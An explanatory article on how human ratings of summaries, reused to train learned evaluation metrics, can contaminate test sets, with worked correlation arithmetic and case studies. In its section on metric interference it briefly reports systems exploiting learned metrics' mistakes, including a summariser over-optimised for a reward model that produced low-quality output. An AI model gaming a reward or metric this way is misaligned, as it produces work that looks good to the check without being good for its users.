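# Contamination when human ratings are reused to train automatic metrics, and how to split the data to prevent it

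## Learned metrics, human ratings and the two sets of splits

An automatic metric is a program that scores machine-written text, such as a summary, a translation or a chatbot's answer, without a person having to grade each output. Researchers use metrics to compare systems (the models that write the text) and to choose settings while building them. Many current metrics are learned metrics, which are models trained on human ratings to predict the quality score a person would give a text. Developers also use human ratings to test a learned metric, by measuring how well its scores agree with them. If the same articles, systems or ratings are used for both training and testing, the reported agreement is too high. Benchmark results can also be distorted when developers train a metric on the benchmark's test articles and then use that metric to improve the systems being compared. Both are cases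 of contamination, or leakage, in which information about test data reaches a model (here a metric or a system) before the test.

### From counting words to predicting ratings

ROUGE, introduced in 2004, has long been the standard metric for summaries. It counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, which is written by a human and comes with the article. *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026), a short history of how researchers have tested text generation, dates the dominance of ROUGE in summarisation, and of the related metric BLEU in translation, to about 2010.

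Counting words takes little computation, but it predictably misjudges summaries that reorder or replace the reference's words. In its simplest form, ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. If the reference is "Bayern Munich beat Porto on Tuesday", the sentence "Porto beat Bayern Munich on Tuesday" scores 6 out of 6 even though it reverses the result. "The German champions defeated their Portuguese opponents this week" is correct but scores 0. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, lowers the first sentence's score to 2 out of 5 but still gives the second 0.

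A learned metric replaces the counting rule with a model that developers fit to people's scores. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, started from BERT, a pretrained language model. They fed it a reference and a candidate sentence together, added one layer that turns BERT's output into a single number ŷ, and adjusted all the weights to bring that number close to the human rating y. The quantity they minimised over n rated sentences was the average squared error:

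$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(y_k-\hat{y}_k\right)^2$$

There are typically only a few thousand rated sentences, so the model was first pre-trained on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs made by garbling and paraphrasing sentences from Wikipedia.

The BLEURT paper tested the metric on data from the 2017 WMT metrics task, a yearly contest for translation metrics. It measured agreement with human ratings by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On average, BLEURT reached 0.625 and sentence-level BLEU 0.324. Leaving ties aside, BLEURT put about 81% of pairs in the same order as the human raters did, and BLEU about 66%. BERTScore compares two texts through a language model's internal representation of their words. It is not trained on ratings, yet its better version reached 0.580, so most of BLEURT's gain over BLEU did not need them.

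Overlap scores also rely on the reference being good. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate summaries of news stories from 1 to 5. The human-written references averaged 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while summaries by BART, a system from 2019, averaged 4.18 and 4.25. Many of the references were bullet points strung together, some with click-bait for other stories. Reiter makes the general point that closeness to the reference is a poor measure of quality once a system may write better than the person who wrote the reference. Developers can train a learned metric on the article and the summary alone, so it can work without a reference. A judge model, a large language model prompted or fine-tuned to act as a metric, can also work without one.

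### One article, two sets of splits

Human ratings therefore serve both as training data for learned metrics and as the standard for meta-evaluation, which measures how well a metric agrees with people. Some collections, such as *SEAHORSE* (2023), serve both purposes from the start.

The test split of CNN/DailyMail includes a news report about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover in front of tourists. CNN/DailyMail is a source benchmark, which is a task dataset of articles with reference summaries that its makers have divided into training, validation and test splits. Several systems, all trained on the training split, wrote summaries of the report, and experts and crowd workers then read the report and rated the summaries. One summary ends a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for consistency with the facts, while the crowd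 workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, apparently mistaking poor style for factual error.

A rating dataset has one record for each rated summary, containing the article, the summary, the name of the system and the scores. A developer who wants to train a metric on this dataset has to divide it into training and test splits, which are independent of the source benchmark's splits. The story of the guard can therefore be in CNN/DailyMail's test split and the rating dataset's training split at the same time.

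| Split | Who uses it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Source benchmark, training | System developers | Training the system |
| Source benchmark, validation | System developers | Choosing settings and versions, often by a metric's scores |
| Source benchmark, test | System developers | Final comparison with other systems |
| Rating dataset, training | Metric developers | Fitting the metric to human ratings |
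| Rating dataset, test | Metric developers | Meta-evaluation of the finished metric |

The term "test set" is therefore ambiguous on its own in this field, and a reader who wants to know whether a metric is uncontaminated has to ask about both sets of splits.

### SummEval and RealSumm

The most widely used rating dataset for summaries is probably SummEval, the collection that Fabbri and colleagues published with their paper. They drew 100 articles at random from CNN/DailyMail's test split and took the summaries that 16 systems had written for each, which makes 1,600. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary. One person's rating of one summary counts as one annotation, so the total is 100 × 16 × 8 = 12,800. Each annotation holds four scores from 1 to 5:

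- coherence: whether the sentences build on one another
- consistency: whether the article supports every statement
- fluency: whether each sentence is well formed
- relevance: whether the summary keeps what matters

That comes to 51,200 single scores.

Other sources give different totals, usually because they count something else. The experts alone made 4,800 annotations. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 models for SummEval, but 23 is the number of papers from which Fabbri and colleagues gathered outputs; people rated only 16 systems. The original table of average ratings has 17 rows of systems because Pegasus appears in two versions.

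Which raters a study uses matters more than how many it uses. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the experts' scores and the crowd's. The experts did not agree well with each other at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which the experts rechecked their outlying scores and could see the scores the others had given. Later users of the data often keep only the experts' scores.

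RealSumm dates from the same year and draws on the same test split. To get articles of varying difficulty, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, sorted the 11,490 test articles into five equal bins by how well the systems' summaries scored on a metric. They took four articles from each bin and did this for each of five metrics, which gave 100 articles, each with summaries from 25 systems. They broke every reference summary into short facts, 10.5 on average, and four crowd workers marked which of those facts they could infer from the system's summary, rather than rating its quality. This produced 100 × 25 × 4 = 10,000 annotations. For each article, Bhandari and colleagues then dropped the worker who disagreed most often with the majority, which left 7,742.

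RealSumm also provides the best evidence in favour of ROUGE. When the systems compared included abstractive ones (those that write new sentences), ROUGE-2 tracked the human ranking of systems better than any other metric, while MoverScore, a newer metric that had done best on older data, fell well behind. The rating method probably helped ROUGE, because the workers checked summaries for facts from the reference, and ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. SummEval's experts judged summaries against the article instead, and ROUGE's agreement with them depended on which quality they were rating. ROUGE-3 had a system-level Kendall correlation of 0.71 with their scores for consistency, while ROUGE-L, the variant based on the longest shared sequence of words, had a correlation of only 0.07 with their scores for coherence. Metrics trained on human ratings don't always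 do better than ROUGE. *References Matter* (2025) reports that BLEURT, which is trained this way, typically does worse than ROUGE on SummEval when it is given a single reference.

Both groups rated test articles, which was a natural choice at the time. Researchers report their systems' results on the test split, so summaries of those articles already existed, and both groups asked the systems' developers for them. Running dozens of systems again on other articles would have taken a lot of work, and the outputs would no longer have matched the published results. The systems had also not trained on the test articles, so the summaries showed how each system handled new text. Both groups wanted the ratings for meta-evaluation, and ROUGE has no training stage into which a rating could leak. Fabbri and colleagues describe only one of the metrics they tested, S³, as trained on human ratings, and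 those ratings came from an older collection.

SummEval is still in regular use six years later. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 judge models rate all 1,600 summaries and compared their ratings with those of the eight human raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a sample of 100 articles from the "test split" of a repackaged copy. SummEval has only 100 articles, so this "test split" is the whole set, with no ratings set aside for training.

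In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of summary quality on expert ratings that researchers had collected to test metrics. The predictors are small classifiers fitted to the internal activations of two judge models, with 1,280 summaries for training and 320 for testing. All 1,600 summaries are of CNN/DailyMail test articles and come from systems published between 2017 and 2019. Haldar and colleagues caution that these summaries contain more surface errors than current models would make.

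### Three forms of agreement

"Agreement with humans" can mean several things, and a metric can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose N systems each summarize M articles. Let $x_{ij}$ be the metric's score for system i's summary of article j, and $z_{ij}$ the human score for the same summary. Let c be Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's correlation coefficient. Pearson's measures how close the points are to a straight line, Spearman's does the same with ranks, and Kendall's compares the order of pairs.

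The pooled correlation puts all N × M summaries into one list:

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = c\big(\{(x_{ij},\,z_{ij})\}_{i=1..N,\;j=1..M}\big)$$

The within-article correlation compares only summaries of the same article, then averages over articles:

$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c\big(\{(x_{ij},\,z_{ij})\}_{i=1..N}\big)$$

The system-level correlation first averages each system's scores over all articles, and then compares the averages:

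$$r_{\text{system}} = c\Big(\Big\{\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}x_{ij},\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}z_{ij}\Big)\Big\}_{i=1..N}\Big)$$

Ranking systems on a benchmark requires the system-level correlation, while picking the best of several summaries of one article requires the within-article correlation. The pooled correlation matters when scores must be comparable across articles, for instance when a developer filters out every summary below some threshold. On SummEval, system-level correlations are generally higher than those for single summaries because averaging over 100 articles cancels much of the noise, but they are computed from only 16 systems.

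Papers use inconsistent names for these two forms of correlation, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the name to which one was used. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, call the within-article form "summary-level" and note that others have used the same term for the pooled form. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, call the within-article form "input level" and the pooled form "global level".

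An invented example shows how far the forms can part. Each cell gives the human score and then the metric's score.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 5 / 0.7 | 4 / 0.8 | 3 / 0.9 |
| Article 2 | 3 / 0.1 | 2 / 0.2 | 1 / 0.3 |
| Average | 4 / 0.4 | 3 / 0.5 | 2 / 0.6 |

Within each article, the metric ranks the three systems in exactly the reverse order, so the within-article and system-level correlations are both −1. The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.58 only because the metric has learned that summaries of Article 1 get higher ratings than those of Article 2.

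Real data are less extreme. In SummEval, Haldar and colleagues found that the article explains almost none of the variation in the experts' ratings, while the system explains up to 31% of it. A metric's pooled correlation on SummEval therefore depends little on whether it can tell articles apart, but possibly a good deal on whether it can tell systems apart. The form of correlation still affects how metrics rank. Gao and colleagues scored SummEval with 32 metrics and ranked the metrics under 12 combinations of grouping and coefficient. No two combinations gave the same ranking, and the grouping made more difference than the coefficient.

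Gao and colleagues also tested which form ranks metrics most consistently. Across 30 sets of ratings, they split the articles at random into halves, ranked the metrics on each half, and measured how well the two rankings matched. With Pearson's coefficient, the agreement was 0.774 for the pooled form, 0.768 for the within-article form and 0.698 for the system-level form. They favour the pooled form based on this and a similar test. But a consistent ranking can still be wrong, as the invented metric shows. The within-article form is nearly as consistent, and it doesn't reward a metric for predicting which articles tend to get high marks.

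## How ratings of test articles leak into a metric

Ratings of test articles can cause contamination in two ways, either of which can happen without the other. A leak into systems happens when developers build a summariser using a metric trained on such ratings and then test the summariser on the same articles. A leak into meta-evaluation happens when the metric's own test contains articles, systems or references from its training data. Simple arithmetic shows how badly this second leak can distort a metric's test results, but apparently nobody has measured how much contamination passes from a metric into a system.

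### Leaks into systems

*SEAHORSE* argues against training metrics on ratings of test articles. It says that a reliable metric is mainly useful for developing models, for example when choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on the validation set, and that a metric trained on test-set ratings "would, in general, lead to overfitting". It adds that most existing rating datasets cover test data, so training metrics on them would contaminate the test set.

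The example leaves a gap. When developers choose hyperparameters on the validation set, the metric scores summaries of validation articles, and its training ratings were about other articles. Five things have to happen before information about the test articles can improve a system's test results:

1. Metric developers train on ratings of summaries of test articles.
2. The metric retains something specific to those articles, beyond what makes a summary good in general.
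3. System developers let the metric's scores decide something, such as a setting, a choice of training data, a reward to maximise or which of several outputs to keep.
4. Through that decision, the article-specific information changes what the system writes about the test articles.
5. The developers report results on those articles.

Whether the information reaches the system's output depends mostly on how the developers use the metric. Suppose they train 20 versions of a summariser and keep the one with the highest average score on the validation set. That choice carries at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information, most of which will concern general quality, so it can carry little about the peculiarities of any test article.

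Reranking leaves much more room for leakage. The system writes several candidates for each article, and the developers keep the one that the metric scores highest. With 20 candidates, the choice for each test article can carry up to 4.3 bits of information. If the metric's training data included 16 rated summaries of the story about the Buckingham Palace guard, and raters preferred those that mentioned the manhole cover, the metric can favour candidates that mention it too. The chosen summary may really be better, but the same system would do less well on a story that nobody had rated, and the test should estimate performance on new stories. *SEAHORSE* lists reranking as an added benefit of metrics that need no reference, and it is a stronger example for the argument than hyperparameter selection.

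Developers can also train a system to maximise the score of a learned metric, which is then called a reward model. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, built a pipeline that comes close to the full leak. They trained a reward model on 2,500 rated summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. It needs no reference, so it can score summaries of any article, including test articles. They then used it to train two summarisers, which they studied on the benchmark's test articles. One of them, NeuralTD, learns afresh for each test article by trying selections of sentences and receiving the reward model's score for each finished summary.

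The ratings came from *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018). Neither paper gives the split the 500 articles came from, and Böhm and colleagues do not discuss overlap. Even complete overlap would have changed little. If all 500 were test articles, they would make up 4.4% of the test split. Five people compared NeuralTD's summaries with those of two other systems on 30 randomly chosen test articles, of which one or two would then be expected to be among the 500. NeuralTD averaged 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 2.27 for the better of the other two systems. People gave these scores, so a flaw in the reward model would have hurt NeuralTD in the comparison.

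### Leaks into meta-evaluation

Test data can leak into a metric's training before anyone has used the metric, usually because the developers split the data at random. They shuffle the rated summaries, train on most of them and test on the rest. If every system in the dataset has summarised every article, then for nearly every test summary, the training data includes other summaries of the same article and others by the same system. The metric can then score well partly by recognising the articles and systems it was trained on.

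Such overlap also arises by accident. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 of the prompts used to train its reward models may overlap with the test prompts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Böhm and colleagues tested their reward model by five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each in turn. They describe dividing the 2,500 summaries but do not mention keeping the five summaries of each article together.

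A metric can most easily memorise how high the ratings of an article's summaries tend to be. For example, every system may do badly at summarising a long court report full of names. A metric that receives the article as input can then learn to give summaries of that report low scores, whatever they contain.

A metric that compares summaries with a reference can also learn about the reference itself. With enough rated summaries, it can learn which poor references in CNN/DailyMail to discount, but this does not help on a new article. Leaving the reference out of the input does not fully solve the problem. Raters for *SEAHORSE* also scored the references, as if they came from a ninth system, and the raters Chaganty and colleagues recruited scored references too. A "reference-free" metric trained on either collection therefore still receives the references for its training articles, as candidate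 summaries.

A system's output often has recognisable features. Chaganty and colleagues replaced each placeholder for an unknown word with a black square before showing summaries to raters. If some systems produce more placeholders than others, the squares help to identify which system wrote a summary. Length, repetition and the amount of copied text can also help. Once a metric has learned that a certain style usually gets high ratings, it can score a summary by its style rather than its content. Chaganty and colleagues write that, in their experience, learned metrics "have trouble generalizing to different systems".

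Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, measured one such shortcut. They applied two metrics for faithfulness (whether the article supports the summary), FactCC and DAE, to the 16 systems in SummEval. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings but at 0.59 with the average length of the passages copied from the article. For DAE the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. Copying is a fair guide to faithfulness when some systems copy and stay accurate while others rephrase and make mistakes, and both metrics ordered about four in five pairs of systems correctly. Among the systems that rephrase and are still faithful, they ordered only 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. FactCC was trained on artificially altered sentences, so it picked up this shortcut without any leak from SummEval. A metric trained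 on ratings of the same systems it is tested on could learn more such shortcuts, and they would raise its test score.

Some annotators are also stricter than others, and some avoid the ends of the scale. Averaging over several raters reduces the effect of these habits, but most summaries in *SEAHORSE* have only one rater. A metric can use a rater's habits to predict ratings if something in the input identifies the rater, for instance because one person rated most of the summaries of certain articles.

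The most direct data on systems and annotators come from speech synthesis, where researchers train models to predict the average listener rating of a clip. In *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2021) kept some systems, speakers, listeners and texts out of training and compared the prediction errors on seen and unseen ones. Their main collection had 7,106 clips from 187 systems, and its test set included six systems absent from the training data. Across their datasets, they found unseen systems "especially challenging".

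*The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (2022) made the same comparison for the predictors that competing teams had submitted. On the main track, unseen listeners were significantly harder for 16 teams, but no team found unseen systems significantly harder. On a second track, whose data differed from the main training set, four teams found unseen systems harder and none found unseen listeners harder. These comparisons are only indirect evidence of memorisation, since the unseen systems may simply have been harder to judge. A cleaner test would be to train the same predictor with and without data from a given system and compare its errors on that system.

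### How far remembered averages can go

An invented dataset shows how much a metric could gain from memory alone. Let 16 systems each summarise 100 articles, and let the human rating of system i's summary of article j be

$$z_{ij}=\mu+a_j+s_i+e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, $a_j$ is how far summaries of article j tend to lie above or below it, $s_i$ is the same for system i, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including rater noise and what is good or bad about this particular summary. We assume the three parts are independent, with variances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which sum to 1.

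A random 80/20 split puts 1,280 of the 1,600 summaries in training and 320 in the test. Each test summary has 15 relatives about the same article, of which about 12 are in training, and 99 by the same system, of which about 79 are in training. Now let a predictor ignore the text and add two remembered averages:

$$\hat z_{ij}=A_j+S_i$$

$A_j$ is the average training rating for article j, and $S_i$ is the average for system i. Both contain μ, which doesn't affect a correlation because it is constant. The 12 ratings behind $A_j$ also vary with the system and with everything else, which adds an error variance of (0.2 + 0.5)/12 ≈ 0.058. For $S_i$, the error variance is (0.3 + 0.5)/79 ≈ 0.010.

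The predictor shares only $a_j$ and $s_i$ with the rating it has to predict, so their covariance is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The predictor's own variance is 0.5 + 0.058 + 0.010 = 0.568, and the pooled correlation is

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.568\times 1}}\approx 0.66$$

On new articles from known systems, the predictor has only $S_i$ to go on:

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2+0.010}}\approx 0.44$$

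If both the article and the system are new, the predictor gives every summary the same score. The correlation between a constant and the human ratings is undefined, but can be treated as 0 in practice. So a metric that cannot judge summaries could reach a correlation of 0.66 under a random split.

The within-article correlation gives a different picture, because $A_j$ is the same for all summaries of an article. Adding the same number to every score does not change a correlation, so whatever the predictor remembers about articles drops out. The article's part drops out of the human ratings as well, which leaves them a variance of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The system averages still differ from one summary to the next, so they continue to count:

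$$r_{\text{within}}=\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.210\times 0.7}}\approx 0.52$$

| Test summaries | Pooled correlation | Within-article correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| New articles, known systems | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Known articles, new systems | 0.50 | 0 |
| New articles, new systems | 0 | 0 |

These are expected values for large samples. A real random split leaves only about three test summaries per article, and a correlation over three points is mostly noise.

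In the first two rows, the within-article correlation is the same whether or not the predictor has seen the articles, so remembered article averages do not inflate it. But someone who reports only this correlation cannot detect that the metric relies on those averages, and the problem will appear only when somebody compares scores across articles. Remembered system averages do inflate the within-article correlation, in full, and this can be detected only by testing on new systems.

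Leakage can inflate system-level correlations even more. Suppose the predictor learns each system's average rating from 80 articles and is then tested on the other 20. Article effects cancel out because the articles are the same for every system, so the variance of the systems' human averages is 0.2 + 0.5/20 = 0.225 on the test articles and 0.2 + 0.5/80 ≈ 0.206 on the training articles. The correlation between the two sets of averages is 0.2/√(0.225 × 0.206) ≈ 0.93, even though the test articles are new and the predictor does not use the text of the summaries.

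The example makes memory more useful than it would usually be, because the predictor knows for certain which system wrote each summary. A real metric usually has the article in its input but has to guess the system from the summary's style. The example's variances are also made up. Chaganty and colleagues measured how much ratings of overall quality on CNN/DailyMail vary between summaries and how much they vary between annotators rating the same summary, and found a variance of 0.28 for each. Annotator noise alone therefore accounts for half the variance in single ratings, the same share as everything apart from article and system in the example.

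According to Haldar and colleagues' figures, known systems are a greater danger than known articles in SummEval. A metric would gain almost nothing from remembering the articles' average ratings. System averages explain up to 31% of the variation in the experts' ratings, so a metric that knew them perfectly could reach a pooled correlation of up to √0.31 ≈ 0.56.

The example understates the problem in another respect, because a metric can memorize more than averages. Two systems that both copy the opening sentences of an article produce nearly the same summary. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the metric has in effect been trained on the test rating. This also raises the within-article correlation. Keeping all summaries of an article on the same side of the split prevents it, but keeping memorized system averages from affecting the result requires testing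 on new systems.

### Evidence on leaks into systems

The arithmetic above concerns the metric's own test. The argument that contamination also reaches systems depends on several plausible steps, which don't always hold. If nobody uses the metric during development, no information can reach a system through it. If the metric works without references and raters did not score the references, it has no reference wording to pass on, but it may still have learned what people liked in other summaries of the same article.

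The effect of a leak also depends on what share of the test articles were rated. SummEval's 100 articles are only 0.9% of CNN/DailyMail's test split, so even if a leak raised a system's ROUGE score by 10 points on each of them, the average over the whole split would rise by less than 0.1 points. The average would rise by the full 10 points if researchers tested the system on only the 100 rated articles, which is tempting because human scores for older systems are already available for comparison.

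A controlled experiment would train two copies of a metric, one on ratings of test articles and one on ratings of validation articles, with the same raters, systems and number of ratings. Developers would then build one version of a new system with each copy, and new human raters would compare the two versions on the test articles and on fresh ones. No such experiment seems to have been published.

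*SEAHORSE* makes a similar-looking comparison between its own metrics, trained on ratings of validation articles, and a metric trained on mFACE, a dataset of rated summaries of test articles from the multilingual benchmark XL-Sum. On mFACE's own ratings in the five languages that both datasets cover, the two approaches have almost the same Pearson correlation for attribution (whether all the information in the summary comes from the article), at 0.50 for *SEAHORSE* and 0.51 for mFACE. The *SEAHORSE* metric has a higher correlation for informativeness (0.50 against 0.47) and a lower one for quality (0.09 against 0.25). The datasets also differ in size, languages and the questions that raters answered, so these gaps cannot be attributed to the choice of articles. Nobody used either metric to develop a system in this comparison, so it doesn't test for leaks into systems, but it suggests that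 training on validation articles need not reduce accuracy much.

In the closest experiment on systems, the test data reached the system directly rather than through a metric. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Multiple References Era*, deliberately fine-tuned a Japanese-to-Chinese translation model on its test set, the Flores200 benchmark. They scored the model before and after with BLEURT and with spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that counts pieces of words. They first used the benchmark's single reference for each sentence and then several references written by GPT-3.5.

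| Scoring | Before | After fine-tuning on the test set | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU, one reference | 27.05 | 35.86 | 8.81 |
| spBLEU, several references | 52.76 | 53.08 | 0.32 |
| BLEURT, one reference | 69.18 | 71.70 | 2.52 |
| BLEURT, several references | 74.41 | 75.73 | 1.32 |

The model had learned the wording of the references, and the gain in spBLEU nearly vanished once other wordings also counted. About half the gain in BLEURT remained. Zeng and colleagues suggest that BLEURT gives high scores to any output close in meaning to a reference, and so does not penalise overfitting. But the fine-tuned model may really have translated these sentences better because it had seen correct translations of them. The experiment included no human ratings that could settle this.

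The translation model saw the reference translations in full, whereas a system developed with a contaminated metric receives only scores or choices based on them. The leak also covered the entire test set, and BLEURT, unlike a contaminated metric, had not been trained on ratings of these translations. The 2.52 points are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the gain from a contaminated metric. Direct exposure to test data also raises summarisers' scores. In one comparison in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), including the test data in fine-tuning raised ROUGE-1 from 27.22 to 33.60.

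Another experiment shows that knowledge of a test set can pass from one model to another. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a teacher model on the test questions of GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and then trained a small student model to imitate the teacher's outputs on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. The student was never trained on GPQA, yet it answered 73.94% of the GPQA questions correctly. The same model trained on the medical questions without a teacher got 25.76%, about what guessing would give. Even when imitation of the teacher made up only a tenth of the training signal, the student reached 48.5%.

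A metric passes on much less information than this teacher did. The student learned from the teacher's scores for every answer option on thousands of questions, and the teacher had nearly memorised the test. A metric gives one number per text and has learned about quality, not correct answers. The effect also varied widely between models, with students from the Llama family scoring between 31% and 40% in the same set-up. The result therefore makes the fourth step in the chain more believable, at least where a metric serves as a training reward, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for summaries.

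Researchers who build reward models already guard against a related problem. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, point out that earlier benchmarks reused prompts from the tests that developers later run on the finished chatbots. If a reward model's benchmark score then predicts how well the chatbot does, the shared prompts may be part of the reason. They took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased real conversations and checked that none of their prompts overlapped with twenty common tests. They did not measure how much contamination this avoided.

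Any experiment on leaks into systems would also have to rule out what Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call metric interference. A system developed with a metric tends to score too high on that metric even when no test article has leaked. Pombal and colleagues used a translation model to generate 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence in the 2023 WMT test set, and a metric to choose one. When they chose with COMET, a learned metric, the COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38 while BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. When they chose with BLEURT, the BLEURT score rose by 1.44 points, more than half the gain Zeng and colleagues got by fine-tuning on a test set, though for a different language pair. Both metrics are older than the test set, so neither can have been trained on ratings of it.

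Interference also occurs when a metric is used in training. Pombal and colleagues used each of three metrics to pick 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, and each metric gave its best score to the system trained on its own selection. In the extreme case, a system learns to exploit the metric's mistakes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shows summaries from a system that had been optimized too far for a high reward and describes them as "long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies".

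Interference and leakage need different remedies. A developer who trains a metric only on validation articles and then uses it to rerank a system's outputs has prevented the leak, but still cannot trust that metric's scores for the reranked outputs. Pombal and colleagues found that metrics closely related to the one used for selection are biased in the same direction, so switching to another metric only partly helps. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one metric to choose translations and five others to evaluate them, including XCOMET, which belongs to the same family as the selection metric. For English to Japanese, it adds human ratings, which are a more reliable check.

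## Choosing which articles to have rated

The designer of a rating dataset chooses its articles, and no later split of the ratings can fully undo that choice. If all the articles come from a source benchmark's test split, every metric trained on any of the ratings will have learned from test articles. The designer can instead use articles from the benchmark's validation split, its training split, or outside the benchmark.

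### Test articles

Test articles suit meta-evaluation, for the same reasons that SummEval and RealSumm used them. They become a problem when someone trains a metric on their ratings, which can happen within a single project.

mFACE began as a comparison of summarisers. Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, wanted to know whether their methods reduced unsupported claims in summaries of XL-Sum, a collection of BBC articles in 45 languages. They drew 100 test articles at random in each language, and three people rated every summary for comprehensibility, attribution and informativeness. Each article apparently came with seven summaries (the reference and six from the team's own models), since 100 × 45 × 7 = 31,500 and the dataset has 31,499.

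Aharoni and colleagues then reused the ratings to train one metric for each quality. They kept 10% for testing and used the rest for training and validation, but they do not mention keeping summaries of the same article together. If they divided the summaries at random, then for each test summary, an average of 5.4 of the six other summaries of the same article were in the training or validation data. The attribution metric's correlation with the test ratings was 0.57, compared with 0.36 for a model trained only to judge whether one text follows from another. Some of that difference may be due to the metric having trained on other summaries of the test articles.

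The systems were also very similar. All six were versions of mT5-XXL, which was trained in three ways and saved at two points each time. Their average comprehensibility ratings lay between 0.84 and 0.86, so the data contain little about how a much worse system writes.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that future work could train summarisers directly towards these qualities, for instance with reinforcement learning. If someone did that with the mFACE metrics and then reported results on XL-Sum's test split, the metrics would already have been trained on ratings of up to 4,500 of the test articles. The developers could leave those articles out of the final test. This would remove only 100 articles per language, but that may be a substantial loss in the smallest languages. XL-Sum has just 1,313 training articles in Scottish Gaelic, and its test split is presumably much smaller.

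Even designers who intend their ratings only for meta-evaluation, as SummEval's did, cannot control how others use them. According to *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation* (2024), the organisers of Eval4NLP 2023, a contest for metrics, used SummEval as training and development data and their own summarisation dataset as the test. The contest's own test can be sound under this arrangement, but a metric tuned on SummEval has learned from CNN/DailyMail test articles. Anyone who later uses that metric to build a CNN/DailyMail summariser is indirectly using information from the test set.

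### Validation articles

*SEAHORSE* took articles for its training and validation ratings from the validation splits of four source datasets, and articles for its test ratings from their test splits. A metric can therefore be trained on the training ratings without seeing the source datasets' test articles, and then tested on summaries of articles absent from those ratings.

| Source dataset | Texts | Languages | Articles | Rated summaries | Per article |
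|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC news | English | 894 | 6,651 | 7.4 |
| XL-Sum | BBC news | English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish, Vietnamese | 12,645 | 38,177 | 3.0 |
| MLSum | Online newspapers | German, Spanish | 5,594 | 12,363 | 2.2 |
| WikiLingua | WikiHow guides | All six | 13,234 | 39,454 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 32,367 | 96,645 | 3.0 |

The summaries come from nine systems, counting the human-written references as one. The other eight are models of very different strength, with 220 million to 540 billion parameters. The team stopped training two of them after only 250 steps so that the data would include bad summaries. Raters could understand 71% of the summaries by the weakest model and 98% of those by the largest model after fine-tuning. Three of the models write only English, so articles in other languages have at most six summaries. Most articles have summaries from only some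 of the systems, but 543 test articles have one from every system that covers their language.

Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to six questions about each summary:

- Can the rater read and understand it?
- Is it free of unnecessary repetition?
- Is it grammatical?
- Does all its information come from the article?
- Does it capture the article's main ideas?
- Does it represent the article concisely?

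Raters saw the article only for the last three questions, and a "no" to the first ended the questionnaire. Before training metrics, the team removed duplicate ratings and every answer other than yes or no, which left 88,280 items. They then trained a separate metric for each question. Other researchers have used the ratings only for testing. *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation* combines them into a single score. An incomprehensible summary gets 0, and any other summary gets 0.2 for each of the remaining five qualities it has.

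The weak point of the design is the validation split, which developers usually use to choose between versions of a system. A metric trained on *SEAHORSE* has already learned from ratings of some of the articles in that split. The paper discusses leakage only from the test set, and apparently nobody has measured the effect of the validation overlap, so its size can only be inferred.

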